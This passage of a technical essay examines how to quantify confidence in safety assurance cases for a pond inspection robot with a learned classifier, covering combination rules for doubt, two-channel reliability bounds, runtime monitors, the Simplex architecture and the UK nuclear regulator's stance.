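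The worst case, like any figure that combines doubt with a failure rate, applies only to the next demand. If the expert has a doubt of 0.05 that the failure rate is at most 0.001 per demand, they should still assign a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.999^1000, or about 35%, to 1,000 demands without a failure.

Another way to reduce the figure is to find out how badly the robot could behave if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for the overall risk:

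`R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not_ok`

`P_ok` is the probability that the argument is correct, `R_ok` is the risk if it is, and `R_not_ok` is the risk if it isn't. Bishop and colleagues set `R_not_ok` to 1 as the worst case. If separate evidence showed that the pond robot would fail on at most 1 demand in 100 even with a false claim in its case, the result would be 0.94 × 0.001 + 0.06 × 0.01, or about 0.0015 instead of 0.061. The evidence has to be separate because the calculation assumes that the main argument has failed. It could come from an independent protective device.

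### Pollock's defence of the weakest link

*Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) defends the weakest-link rule as an account of rational belief. On this view, a deductive argument justifies its conclusion to the same degree as its least justified premise. If some steps are defeasible, meaning that new information could overturn them, the conclusion is only as justified as the weakest of the premises and the reasons behind those steps.

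Pollock's main argument starts with 100 independent premises, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is about 0.37. If justification worked like probability, nobody could be justified in using all 100 premises to reach a conclusion. Yet an engineer will readily calculate the size of a bridge girder from a hundred measurements.

Pollock added two arguments in *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*. First, necessary truths have probability 1, so if justification were a probability, people would have been fully justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. Second, a person or machine has to work out degrees of justification quickly, in the background, while reasoning. Multiplying them, unlike taking the minimum, requires checking which premises are independent of each other, and even checking whether two statements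 are logically equivalent can take arbitrarily long.

These arguments support the rule for Pollock's degrees of justification, which he insisted are not probabilities. Confidence in an assurance case usually is a probability, and the confidence of the weakest premise is then only an upper limit on the probability that all the premises are true. If an assessor's 99% judgements are accurate and independent, about 63% of cases with 100 such premises contain at least one false premise. Assessors also have months to consider how their doubts are related, so they don't need a rule that can be applied in half a second.

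The bridge example also seems weaker than Pollock thought. The claim that all 100 measurements are within tolerance may well deserve a confidence of only 0.37, but the girder doesn't need all of them to be right. It will hold if a few are slightly off, because small errors partly cancel and engineers add a safety margin. The pond robot's argument can tolerate some error in its failure rates, but none in the side-claim that connects the classifier's test results to the core's beliefs. If that claim is badly wrong, the proof and the test statistics can't make up for it.

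Pollock also denied that separate arguments for the same conclusion add up. He held that two arguments justify it only as much as the better one does. In his view, people usually expect two witnesses to be better than one because of what they know about witnesses. If Bill and Stew are each reliable alone but enjoy fooling people together, a surprising story is less likely to be true when both of them tell it.

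Pollock's rule for premises that must all be true takes the minimum of their confidence values, which is the most optimistic result the Fréchet bounds allow. His rule for separate arguments that would each be enough alone takes the maximum, which is the most cautious result they allow. A safety assessor who knows nothing about how the arguments are related therefore has reason to adopt the second rule but not the first.

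### Bloomfield and Rushby's old and new rules

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, measured confidence as a probability and calculated it only for arguments that reviewers had already found logically sound. Their product rule multiplies the confidences in the sub-claims. Their sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, which gives the lower Fréchet bound.

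Both rules reduce confidence at every level of the tree. A case with 100 pieces of evidence, each at 0.99 confidence, has an overall confidence of about 0.37 under the product rule and zero under the sum of doubts, almost regardless of how the argument arranges the evidence. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore stopped recommending the two rules for general use.

They now think of the doubt about a claim as a collection of concerns, which are possible situations where the claim would be false. Each sub-claim eliminates some concerns, and the right formula depends on how the eliminated concerns overlap. The table applies their formulas to two sub-claims with confidences of 0.99 and 0.95, where *c* is confidence, *d* is doubt and *w* is a share of the concerns. The pond examples are invented.

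| Relation between the sub-claims | Formula | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse: they address the same concerns in independent ways | 1 − d₁ × d₂ | 0.9995 | A proof about the core and tests of the core |
| Partitioned: each addresses its own share of the concerns | w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ | 0.986 | Clear water (90% of concerns) and murky water (10%) |
| Contained: one eliminates everything the other does | max(c₁, c₂) | 0.99 | A proof for all inputs and a check of some of them |
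| Cumulative: the argument needs both, in sequence | c₁ × P(second claim, given the first) | 0.9405 | A proof about the core and tests of the classifier |

The last result assumes that learning the truth of the first claim wouldn't change the assessor's confidence in the second.

For the same two inputs, the remaining doubt ranges from 0.0005 to about 0.06, a factor of more than 100. Bloomfield and Rushby's comparison has a similar spread. For three sub-claims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the old and new formulas give values from 0.55 to 0.997. Choosing the wrong formula can cause a larger error than misjudging the inputs.

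Bloomfield and Rushby's example of the diverse case concerns unreachable code, which is code that should never run. Testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis (examining the program without running it) gives 90%, so the doubts are 0.05 and 0.10. The product of the doubts is 0.005, which raises confidence to 99.5%. They then multiply this by their confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and sufficient. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%, lower than the 95% from testing alone.

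The example for the partitioned case divides the risks between one hazard alone (60%), another alone (30%) and everything else (10%). Confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% in the corresponding sub-claims give a weighted average of 90.5%. This is higher than the lowest of the three confidences, so it can't be the probability that all three sub-claims are true, which is at most 80%.

If the next obstacle has a 90% chance of being in clear water and a 10% chance of being in murky water, the average, 0.986, is the probability that the claim about the water it is in is true. That is too high as a confidence that the classifier is good enough in both kinds of water. An assessor who needs both claims to hold should use the lower Fréchet bound, 0.94.

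Barrett and colleagues (2025) give an example of the cumulative case from outside robotics in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They examined an argument that a company would take a dangerous function of an advanced AI system out of service within a week. The argument had three sub-claims: monitoring detects every new kind of cyber attack within a day, staff update the safety case within five days of detection, and the company takes the system offline within a day of finding that the safety claim no longer holds. Confidence in these sub-claims was 48%, 81% and 56%, respectively.

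Summing the doubts gives a confidence of zero for this argument, and the product gives 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby later pointed out that the product is exact here, because each sub-claim already assumes that the previous step has succeeded. The weakest-link rule would give 48%, more than twice as much. Even perfect detection would raise the product only to 45%.

An argument that combines a proof about the core with tests of the classifier is cumulative, because it needs both claims and neither piece of evidence removes doubts about the other component. If different teams built the two components and the doubts are unrelated, the product, 0.9405, is a fair estimate. If the assessor can't tell how the doubts are related, 0.94 is the safe figure. The rules that Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew from general use are therefore still right for this step, as they acknowledge for cumulative arguments.

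### Two lines of evidence for one claim

The pond robot's proofs and tests support different claims, so they do not form a diverse argument, even though the methods are very different. If both methods supported the same claim, for example because engineers both proved and tested the core, the assessor might multiply the doubts, and 0.01 × 0.05 would leave a doubt of 0.0005. Because one method supports a claim about the core and the other a claim about the classifier, the doubts add up to as much as 0.06.

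Doubts can be multiplied only if they are independent, and a proof and a test campaign for the same claim usually share something, such as a reading of the requirement. Suppose 0.004 of the doubt about the proof is the chance that the requirement doesn't say what people meant, and the testers judged outcomes against the same wording. Passing more tests doesn't reduce that 0.004. Only the remaining doubts, 0.006 for the proof and 0.046 for the tests, can be multiplied, so the total is about 0.0043, more than eight times the 0.0005 that full independence would give.

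Independence matters most when each line of evidence is weak. If two lines each give 49% confidence, the formula for diverse evidence gives 74%, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that the correct figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

For complicated dependencies they recommend a Bayesian belief network, a diagram with arrows showing which uncertain quantities depend on which others. The assessor supplies the probabilities, and software calculates the consequences. In their example, engineers use one specification to derive a program and its test oracle, the means of judging whether each test passed. The specification is 99% likely to be correct. If it is, the program is 99% likely to be correct and the oracle is 95% likely to be.

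With these figures, an incorrect program still passes its tests 33% of the time, and passing raises confidence in the program only from about 98.5% to 99.5%. If the engineers first require strong evidence that the specification is testable, an incorrect program passes only 13% of the time, and confidence after a pass is 99.85%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that all these numbers are invented, and they consider the relationships between them more informative than the values.

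The example also shows when overall confidence can exceed confidence in the least certain item. The oracle has only about a 94% chance of being correct, but confidence in the program reaches 99.5% because a program can be correct even if its oracle is faulty, and the assessor had good reason to trust the program before the tests. The pond robot's case has no comparable grounds for trusting its classifier. If the claim about the miss rate is badly wrong, the quality of the core doesn't make the top claim any more likely to be true.

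### Do the methods give sensible results?

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) tested twelve published methods at NASA. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used theories of evidence that separate belief from uncertainty, and one used weighted averages. Where possible, the researchers first reproduced an example from the method's inventors, then changed its inputs to see whether the answer remained plausible. Starting from the original examples made it harder for the inventors to object that the researchers had misused their method.

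The NASA report found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. The other three went untested because two had no reproducible worked example and the third had an example that didn't lend itself to a convincing variation. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) goes further than the NASA report, saying that all twelve methods can give implausible results.

Averaging confidence across an argument can hide a serious gap among many good results. Suppose a case covers 20 hazards, with a confidence of 0.99 for 19 of them and 0.10 for the last. The average is about 0.95, although the robot is probably unsafe. The average also depends on how the author divides the argument. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author replaces the first with ten smaller sub-claims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.

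In a third example, Graydon and Holloway examined a method that used Bayesian belief networks for an argument covering a list of hazards. When they reduced confidence in the completeness of the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90.0% to 86.4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of these methods try to decide whether an argument is sound and measure how strong it is at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers settle soundness first. They would not accept a sub-claim at 0.10 as true, so they would repair the case before anyone calculated an average. For the list of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the side-claim, which gives 89.9% when that confidence is 99.9% and practically zero when it is 0.01%.

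This reply works well for extreme values but less well for moderate ones. Suppose the twentieth hazard has a confidence of 0.80, and the reviewers accept the claim about it as true. The average is now 0.98, but the probability that the robot handles all 20 hazards is at most 0.80. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their new formulas aren't very sensitive to one weak sub-claim among many, and they suggest also calculating the product and the sum of doubts as a warning. For a safety claim that needs every hazard under control, it would be better to base the overall confidence on those calculations than to use them only as a warning.

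They call the example of the ten smaller sub-claims contrived. They argue that if somebody divided one test campaign into ten, each part would provide less confidence than the whole, so the total would change appropriately. For the pond robot, whether the total changes appropriately depends on the formula. A clean run of 6,000 encounters gives 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most 5 obstacles in 10,000, and a clean run of 600 gives only about 26%. Averaging ten such runs still gives about 26%. Multiplying their doubts, as the diverse formula does, gives 95% again, which is correct because the ten runs are independent evidence for the same claim. Dividing the campaign does no harm if the assessor recognises this and chooses the diverse formula.

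Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint was missing evidence. The inventors of ten of the twelve methods had offered no empirical assessment. For another method, 31 master's students judged a few sample arguments. Their judgements differed from the method's results by roughly one step on a five-point scale, about as much as they differed from their own earlier judgements. In a survey about the twelfth method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the rest were neutral, but an opinion survey can't show that it would.

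Bloomfield and Rushby support their new formulas with derivations and examples, which show that the arithmetic follows from the assumptions, but Graydon and Holloway asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. A historical study could calculate the confidence in claims from old assurance cases and check how many turned out to be false. Because serious failures are rare, it would need many cases, and claims about components would probably give results sooner than claims about whole systems. In a revised version of *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) still recommend their method only as an addition to logical review and the search for defeaters.

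### How practitioners judge confidence

Practitioners rarely calculate their confidence in assurance cases. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners. Only one thought well of quantitative methods, according to Barrett and colleagues. That practitioner had used Bayesian belief networks and found that experts could give useful opinions about the probabilities. Others doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number", as Bloomfield and Rushby report, or that the results would be trustworthy.

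This shows which methods practitioners trust, not which give accurate answers. Nobody has compared many of their unaided judgements, or many of the formulas' results, with what happened later.

Diemert and colleagues describe one alternative, which is to count defeaters. If the developers have listed 20 reasons for doubt and resolved 18, they report "18 out of 20". The method's proponents call this a Baconian probability, but it isn't a probability of 0.9, and the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. For the pond robot, the two unresolved defeaters might be a missing signature and the lack of tests in murky water. The count treats these alike, so a reader of the case would need to see the list.

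Barrett and colleagues chose Assurance 2.0 from among such methods for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They chose it partly because it has a way to calculate confidence and partly because Bloomfield and Rushby expected it to escape Graydon and Holloway's objections. They also repeat Bloomfield and Rushby's warning that the absolute confidence values for high-level claims mean little and that people should use them only for comparisons. In a large argument, small doubts about many pieces of evidence can also become a large doubt about the conclusion.

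The pond robot's confidence figures are also reasonable to use for comparisons. The range from 0.94 to 0.95 depends on two judgements that another assessor might make differently. But any assessor who doubts the classifier more than the core will find that extra pond trials can raise confidence more than a second proof can. Fairly large errors in the numbers wouldn't change that conclusion, but they would undermine a decision to accept the robot because its confidence is above 0.93.

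*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic to calculate confidence through the whole argument. Subjective logic replaces a single confidence value with three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which can separate situations that a figure for belief alone would merge. A belief of 0.6 in claim 2 might come with a disbelief of 0.4 because the classifier has missed several racks, or with an uncertainty of 0.4 because hardly anybody has tested it. The engineers should improve the classifier in the first case and start by testing it in the second.

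## Can an independent guard or monitor remove the limit set by the learned component?

In the pond robot, the classifier and the core are in series, so a failure of either one can cause a collision. The contact whiskers in Anderson and Dennis's design change this. They detect a rack without the camera and cut the power to the propellers without the core, so the robot drives into the rack only if its own avoidance and the whiskers both fail. The two channels are then in parallel:

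`P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of the two failure rates`

This holds however the two channels' failures are related. Even a useless classifier can't make the combined figure worse than the figure for the whiskers alone, so the learned component no longer limits the case. How much lower the combined figure can go depends on whether the assessor may multiply the two channels' figures.

### A tested channel beside a possibly perfect one

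Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplying is justified. Their example is the Sizewell B reactor, whose protection system has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly be free of faults, so it had to meet a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The other channel is hard-wired and so much simpler that an assessor might believe it has no design faults.

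Call the main channel A and its failure rate pA. Call the simple channel B and its probability of imperfection pB. A perfect B never fails, so a demand can end in an accident only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does:

`P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB`

Suppose the pond robot's own avoidance fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the whiskers have a probability of imperfection of 0.01. The bound is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure by testing alone would require about 300,000 encounters without a failure.

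The multiplication is valid because whether B is imperfect depends on its design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. Unusually murky water may make the classifier miss a rack, but it can't put a design fault into the whiskers. Multiplying by B's failure rate instead would be wrong, since whatever made the demand hard for A might also make it hard for B.

The claim of perfection must cover everything in channel B, from sensing the obstacle to stopping the robot. For the whiskers, a design fault might be a gap wide enough for a pipe to reach the hull. Wear is different because a worn switch fails on only some contacts. Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of the calculation but say these are easy to add. If the switch sticks on 1 contact in 1,000, independently of the classifier's failures, the bound rises to 1.1 in 100,000.

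A sonar guard would have more trouble meeting this condition. The program that reads the sonar may be perfect, but a thin rod at an awkward angle may return hardly any echo. Littlewood and Rushby treat the match between a sensor reading and the event it represents as a matter of reliability, because it varies from one demand to the next. The assessor therefore needs a failure rate for the guard's sensing, and can't simply multiply that rate by the classifier's.

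The two channels also have to share as little as possible. Neither can stop a current from carrying the robot into a rack after the power is off. Claim 3 allows such overruns to cause up to 3 collisions in 10,000 demands, which is thirty times the 1 in 100,000. If they are that frequent, the stopping distance of a robot with good whiskers deserves more attention than its classifier.

### When the two numbers are uncertain

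The formula applies only if the assessor knows pA and pB. In practice an assessor has only beliefs about them, and the same worry can affect both beliefs. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, someone sees A fail in testing, wonders whether the developers understood the requirements, and then trusts B less too.

An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers underestimated how far the robot drifts. If they did, "obstacle ahead" becomes true too late on 1 demand in 10, and the whiskers are certainly too short. If they didn't, neither channel ever fails. The average of pA is then 0.001 and the average of pB is 0.01, just as before. But the average of their product is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001, a hundred times the product of the averages.

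Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by collecting all such shared worries in one number, *C*, and assuming that the system certainly fails if any of them is justified:

`P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB`

Here pA and pB are the assessor's average estimates if no shared fault exists. The suggested value for *C* is 1 in 100,000, the limit that UK nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. The total for the pond robot is then about 2 in 100,000. A tenfold improvement in either channel would reduce it only to 1.1 in 100,000, because shared faults keep it from falling below 1 in 100,000.

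Another approach doesn't require a value for *C*. Littlewood and Povyakalo studied the same two-channel system in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one of their results as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.001 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.01 can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000. The beliefs needn't be independent, because adding the doubts already allows for the worst case. The drawback is that 15% doubt is large for such an ambitious claim.

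### Why the verified core is not a second channel

The formula does not apply to the classifier and the core. Multiplying the classifier's tested failure rate of 5 in 10,000 by the core's 0.01 probability of imperfection gives 5 in a million, which is too low by a factor of 100.

In the two-channel system, a perfect B prevents the accident when A fails, but a perfect core can't prevent a collision when the classifier misses a rack, because it acts only on what the classifier reports. The collision rate from missed racks is therefore still 5 in 10,000.

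Littlewood and Rushby have a second formula that makes the error easy to spot. It is for systems in which a simple monitor watches a complex channel and raises an alarm:

`rate of undetected failures ≤ M + (failure rate of the channel × pB)`

*M* is the rate of failures caused by anything the channel and its monitor share, such as a sensor. *M* may be tiny if the monitor has its own sensing. A core that takes its predicates from the classifier also misses everything the classifier misses, so *M* is 5 in 10,000 and the second term hardly matters.

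Most real guards are only partly independent of the network. A conventional program that looks for straight edges in the same camera image wouldn't share the network's mistakes, but a dirty lens could make both fail. The engineers would have to include lens failures in *M* and could take credit for the guard only against other failures.

### Two channels that can both fail

If engineers can't claim that either channel is perfect, they might still hope that two separately developed channels rarely fail on the same demand. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. The programs determined from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests before all 27 ran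 on the same million random inputs. Another program, already tested on several million cases, supplied the correct answers.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

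The pairs varied widely around the average. In a million inputs, program 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and program 25, from California, failed 97 times. Multiplying their failure rates gives an expected 0.2 joint failures, but they failed together 94 times. Running both in parallel would have been almost no better than running program 25 alone. Program 24, also from California, failed 260 times but never at the same time as program 3, so those two would have made an excellent pair. An engineer could not have identified the better pair from the programs' separate failure rates.

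Some of the shared faults came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for either mistake, so a clearer specification might not have prevented them.

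Knight and Leveson were careful not to overstate their result. The experiment used one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. It also leaves open whether several versions are better than one, and Littlewood and Rushby read later work by the same researchers as evidence that the average benefit can be considerable. Proponents of multi-version programming still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it incorrectly. The experiment convincingly shows that independence needs evidence, which is all an assurance case needs from it.

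Evidence that two channels fail independently is hard to get for systems that must almost never fail, where it would be most valuable. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for such systems. To measure how often two channels fail together, engineers have to run the pair until it fails, which takes as long as testing one very reliable system.

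Two image classifiers could easily behave like programs 3 and 25. Suppose that each misses 5% of racks in murky water and none in clear water, and that murky water makes up 10% of encounters. Each then misses 5 racks in 1,000 overall, and multiplying the two overall rates suggests that both would miss the same rack 2.5 times in 100,000. But because both miss racks only in murky water, the true joint rate is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 25 in 100,000, even if their errors are independent within murky water. If they were trained on the same images, the joint rate could be much higher.

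For the same reason, adding channels helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But suppose all five miss the same 2% of objects, perhaps because nothing similar was in the training data, and make their other errors independently. The vote then misses about 2.5% of objects instead of 0.9%.

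Language models have made this old question practical again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle to writing a program several times, and that people are now experimenting with many machine-written versions of one specification. Versions from a single model have far more in common than those written by Knight and Leveson's students, who had different teachers and worked separately. An assessor should therefore expect more shared faults until someone measures them.

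### Monitors that watch the network

A second channel that can recognise racks by itself may be too expensive, or may need another neural network. A cheaper alternative is a monitor that detects when the classifier is probably wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues at the consultancy Adelard sort such monitors by what they observe.

An environment monitor checks whether the inputs come from conditions that the network can handle. Ordinary sensors can easily measure large departures from those conditions. A photocell can detect when the light is too poor for a drone, and a turbidity meter could detect when the water is too cloudy for the pond robot. Engineers can assure such a device in the usual way, and it doesn't share the camera's faults. However, it can only detect conditions that somebody thought of. A turbidity meter, for example, would not detect a rack in an unusual colour.

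For subtler differences, developers often ask the network itself. In one method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, the network outputs a prediction *P* and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. During training, the developers compare the correct answer *T* not with *P* but with a mixture:

`cP + (1 − c)T`

A low *c* moves the mixture towards the correct answer, so the network learns to lower *c* when it is likely to be wrong. A separate penalty for low confidence discourages it from doing so all the time. The resulting *c* can be a useful warning of unfamiliar images, but like other confidence scores it isn't a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing each version of the network.

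A health monitor checks for signs that the network's answer may be unreliable. Attribution-based confidence, for instance, first identifies the parts of an image that most affect the answer. It then makes many altered copies, mostly by changing those parts, and counts how many get the same answer as the original. If small changes often flip the answer, the monitor reports low confidence. But a wrong answer can also be stable. If the classifier takes every picture of a rack in brown water for open water, all the copies get the same wrong answer and the monitor reports high confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advise against using this method without other guards.

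Behaviour monitors compare a component's inputs and outputs with limits on what is plausible. One for the pond robot might flag a rack that was two metres away and disappears in the next frame, but it would miss a rack that the classifier never reported. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that a tiny change in a network's input can make its output jump without exceeding the permitted limits, so this kind of monitor can't detect the jump.

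Monitors that depend on training data or on the network's own signals leave engineers with much the same assurance problem. Suppose the team wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a monitor catches at least 90% of the classifier's misses. The monitor would have to catch 29 misses out of 29. If the classifier misses 5 obstacles in 10,000, collecting 29 misses takes about 58,000 encounters. If the claim were true, the combined miss rate would be at most 5 in 100,000, but the team could have shown that directly with 60,000 encounters in which the combined system missed nothing, so assessing the monitor separately saves almost no testing. Artificially difficult images would produce misses faster, but the team would then have to argue that the monitor catches natural misses as often as artificial ones.

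*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that estimates an aircraft's position from runway images, and its own error, with subpixel precision. Other software can use the error estimate to detect faults. If well calibrated, this estimate is much better than an arbitrary score. But calibration is itself a test result, and it holds only for images like those in the test.

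Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example because guards need more assurance than the component they protect, and a learned guard may be impossible to verify. They also recommend giving the guard a different type of input and a separate computer.

### Handing control to something simpler

The Simplex architecture is a standard engineering design that combines an advanced controller, which has no safety guarantee, with a simple, safe one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let people try out new controllers safely on critical systems. The advanced controller runs the system most of the time, while a monitor watches the system's state and hands control to the safe controller when danger approaches. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses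 that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe. A controller that just stops the pond robot would therefore be enough.

The hard part is deciding when to switch, because the monitor must act while the safe controller can still prevent the accident. At 0.5 metres per second, the pond robot needs 1 metre of clearance. A guard with the same delay and errors has to intervene whenever something in the robot's path is closer than that. If the inspection requires the camera to be within 60 centimetres of a rack, the guard will stop every approach.

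*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes this as potentially sacrificing performance for safety. At half speed, the pond robot travels 0.1 metres during processing instead of 0.2. If its braking distance falls with the square of its speed, it needs about 0.16 metres to brake instead of 0.65. The limit then falls to roughly 0.41 metres, so the robot can inspect the rack, but the approach takes twice as long. A guard that measures speed could apply the shorter limit only when the robot is moving slowly.

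The best-documented demonstration with a neural network is a Collins Aerospace system for taxiing aircraft, described in Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). Engineers can't trace anything in a network's code to a requirement, so they can't rule out unintended behaviour by inspecting it. The company therefore surrounded the network with several different monitors, which could switch the aircraft to a safe alternative. The design followed an existing standard for unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The team verified a model of the architecture, generated critical components from formal specifications, and built an assurance case from the architecture.

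The team ran the demonstration on Boeing's platform for autonomous taxiing and gave the network a simulated defect. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is good evidence that the design works and that the monitors can catch the defect the team chose, but it doesn't give a failure rate. To estimate one, the team would need a representative sample of the network's real mistakes. In its slides, Collins Aerospace accepts that the network may still contain surprises and relies on the architecture to keep them from affecting safety. This works only if the monitors also catch defects that nobody simulated.

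NASA has flight-tested monitors of this kind. Ancel (2024) describes a small unmanned aircraft, intended for use over cities, with safety software that runs independently of the autopilot. The software estimates risk during the flight and can start an emergency procedure by itself or through the pilot. Its independence protects against faults in the autopilot, but would not protect against a bad position estimate if the software and the autopilot both relied on the same receiver. An assessor would again have to include that risk in *M*.

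### Recovery and false alarms

A guard that detects danger must also respond usefully. Bloomfield and colleagues list correcting the course, continuing at lower speed, halting temporarily and abandoning the mission as possible responses. The right choice depends on whether the system has a safe state. A reactor can shut down and the pond robot can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so its monitor needs another working system to take over.

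Every guard will sometimes act when there is no danger. Suppose a sonar guard checks for obstacles 10 times a second and 1 check in 10,000 gives a false alarm. The robot will stop for no reason about every 17 minutes. The engineers could require three alarms in a row before the robot stops, which would prevent stops caused by isolated errors but not those caused by a cloud of bubbles that lasts a second. This requirement would also delay a real stop by 0.2 seconds, in which the robot travels another 10 centimetres.

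Littlewood and Rushby recount that an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently in 1997. One of its monitors was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The monitor reset the connection, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented this.

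In 2005, two engines of an A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but another computer discarded its warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. This rule made the warning depend on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added the rule to suppress false alarms.

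In their view, a monitor should check a property taken directly from the safety case rather than the detailed requirements of the component it watches. For the A340, that property would have been the distribution of fuel between the tanks. Monitoring it would have revealed the problem much earlier and seemed unlikely to cause false alarms. For the pond robot, the monitor would check the distance to the nearest solid object rather than whether the classifier sends a message on time.

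The more harm a false alarm can do, the better the guard has to be. If an unnecessary alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the probability of the monitor having any fault that causes one might need to be as low as 1 in a million. If tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise an alarm, 1 in 1,000 may be low enough. For a robot that merely stops in still water, the requirement is even less strict.

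### Protection around the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers should treat a neural network as untrusted and put conventional protection around it. Their reason is that people need to know how a critical component works and how it fails in order to rely on it, and for neural networks they don't. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call this approach "safe use of AI" and contrast it with "safe AI", the attempt to make the network itself trustworthy. They think the second approach is intrinsically difficult and usually provides little credible assurance.

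The two-channel result supports most of this argument. A simple guard with a 0.01 probability of imperfection lowers the bound on the system's failure probability by a factor of 100, which no realistic amount of testing could do for a classifier. But the bound is the product of the guard's probability of imperfection and the classifier's failure rate, so halving the failure rate also halves the bound. A better classifier also triggers the guard less often. Improving the network is therefore more useful than Bloomfield and Rushby's contrast suggests, provided the safety claim doesn't depend on the network alone.

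A more serious difficulty is that a guard must perceive the danger. A whisker can detect a rack by touch, but no equally simple device on a self-driving car can detect that a child is about to step off the kerb. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is hard to achieve without AI, so the guard may use AI too. If it relied on the same network as the main system, it would miss whatever that network missed, however simple its own rules were. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be diverse from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. An assessor then has two tested channels again and needs evidence about how often they fail together.

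Some tasks need AI to find an answer but not to check it. If a language model plans a route through a pond, a conventional program can check the route against a surveyed map. This works without trusting the model, as long as the map is right.

Other tasks have no such check. Bloomfield and Rushby mention general office work by language models, where people often can't specify a correct answer in advance and can only say "I know it when I see it". The pond robot has a task like this if its language model writes inspection reports. When a report states that a weld shows no corrosion, neither the whiskers nor a map can confirm it, and a second model may have learned to overlook the same faint stains. The site could have a qualified person look at the images before anyone lifts the rack, but the safety case would then depend on how often that person misses corrosion after reading a report that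 says there is none.

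## What have regulators accepted, and what have they refused?

An operator can make little use of a proof, a test record and a guard unless the regulator accepts the argument that joins them. For a robot on a UK nuclear site, the regulator is ONR. It has published a good deal about AI in recent years, but most of this is neither law nor a decision about a particular machine. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) notes that nuclear installations have so far put AI into operation in only a few cases, and that its use is especially limited where it supports a safety function. The record therefore shows more about what regulators expect and doubt than about what they have accepted or refused.

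### Law, guidance and advice

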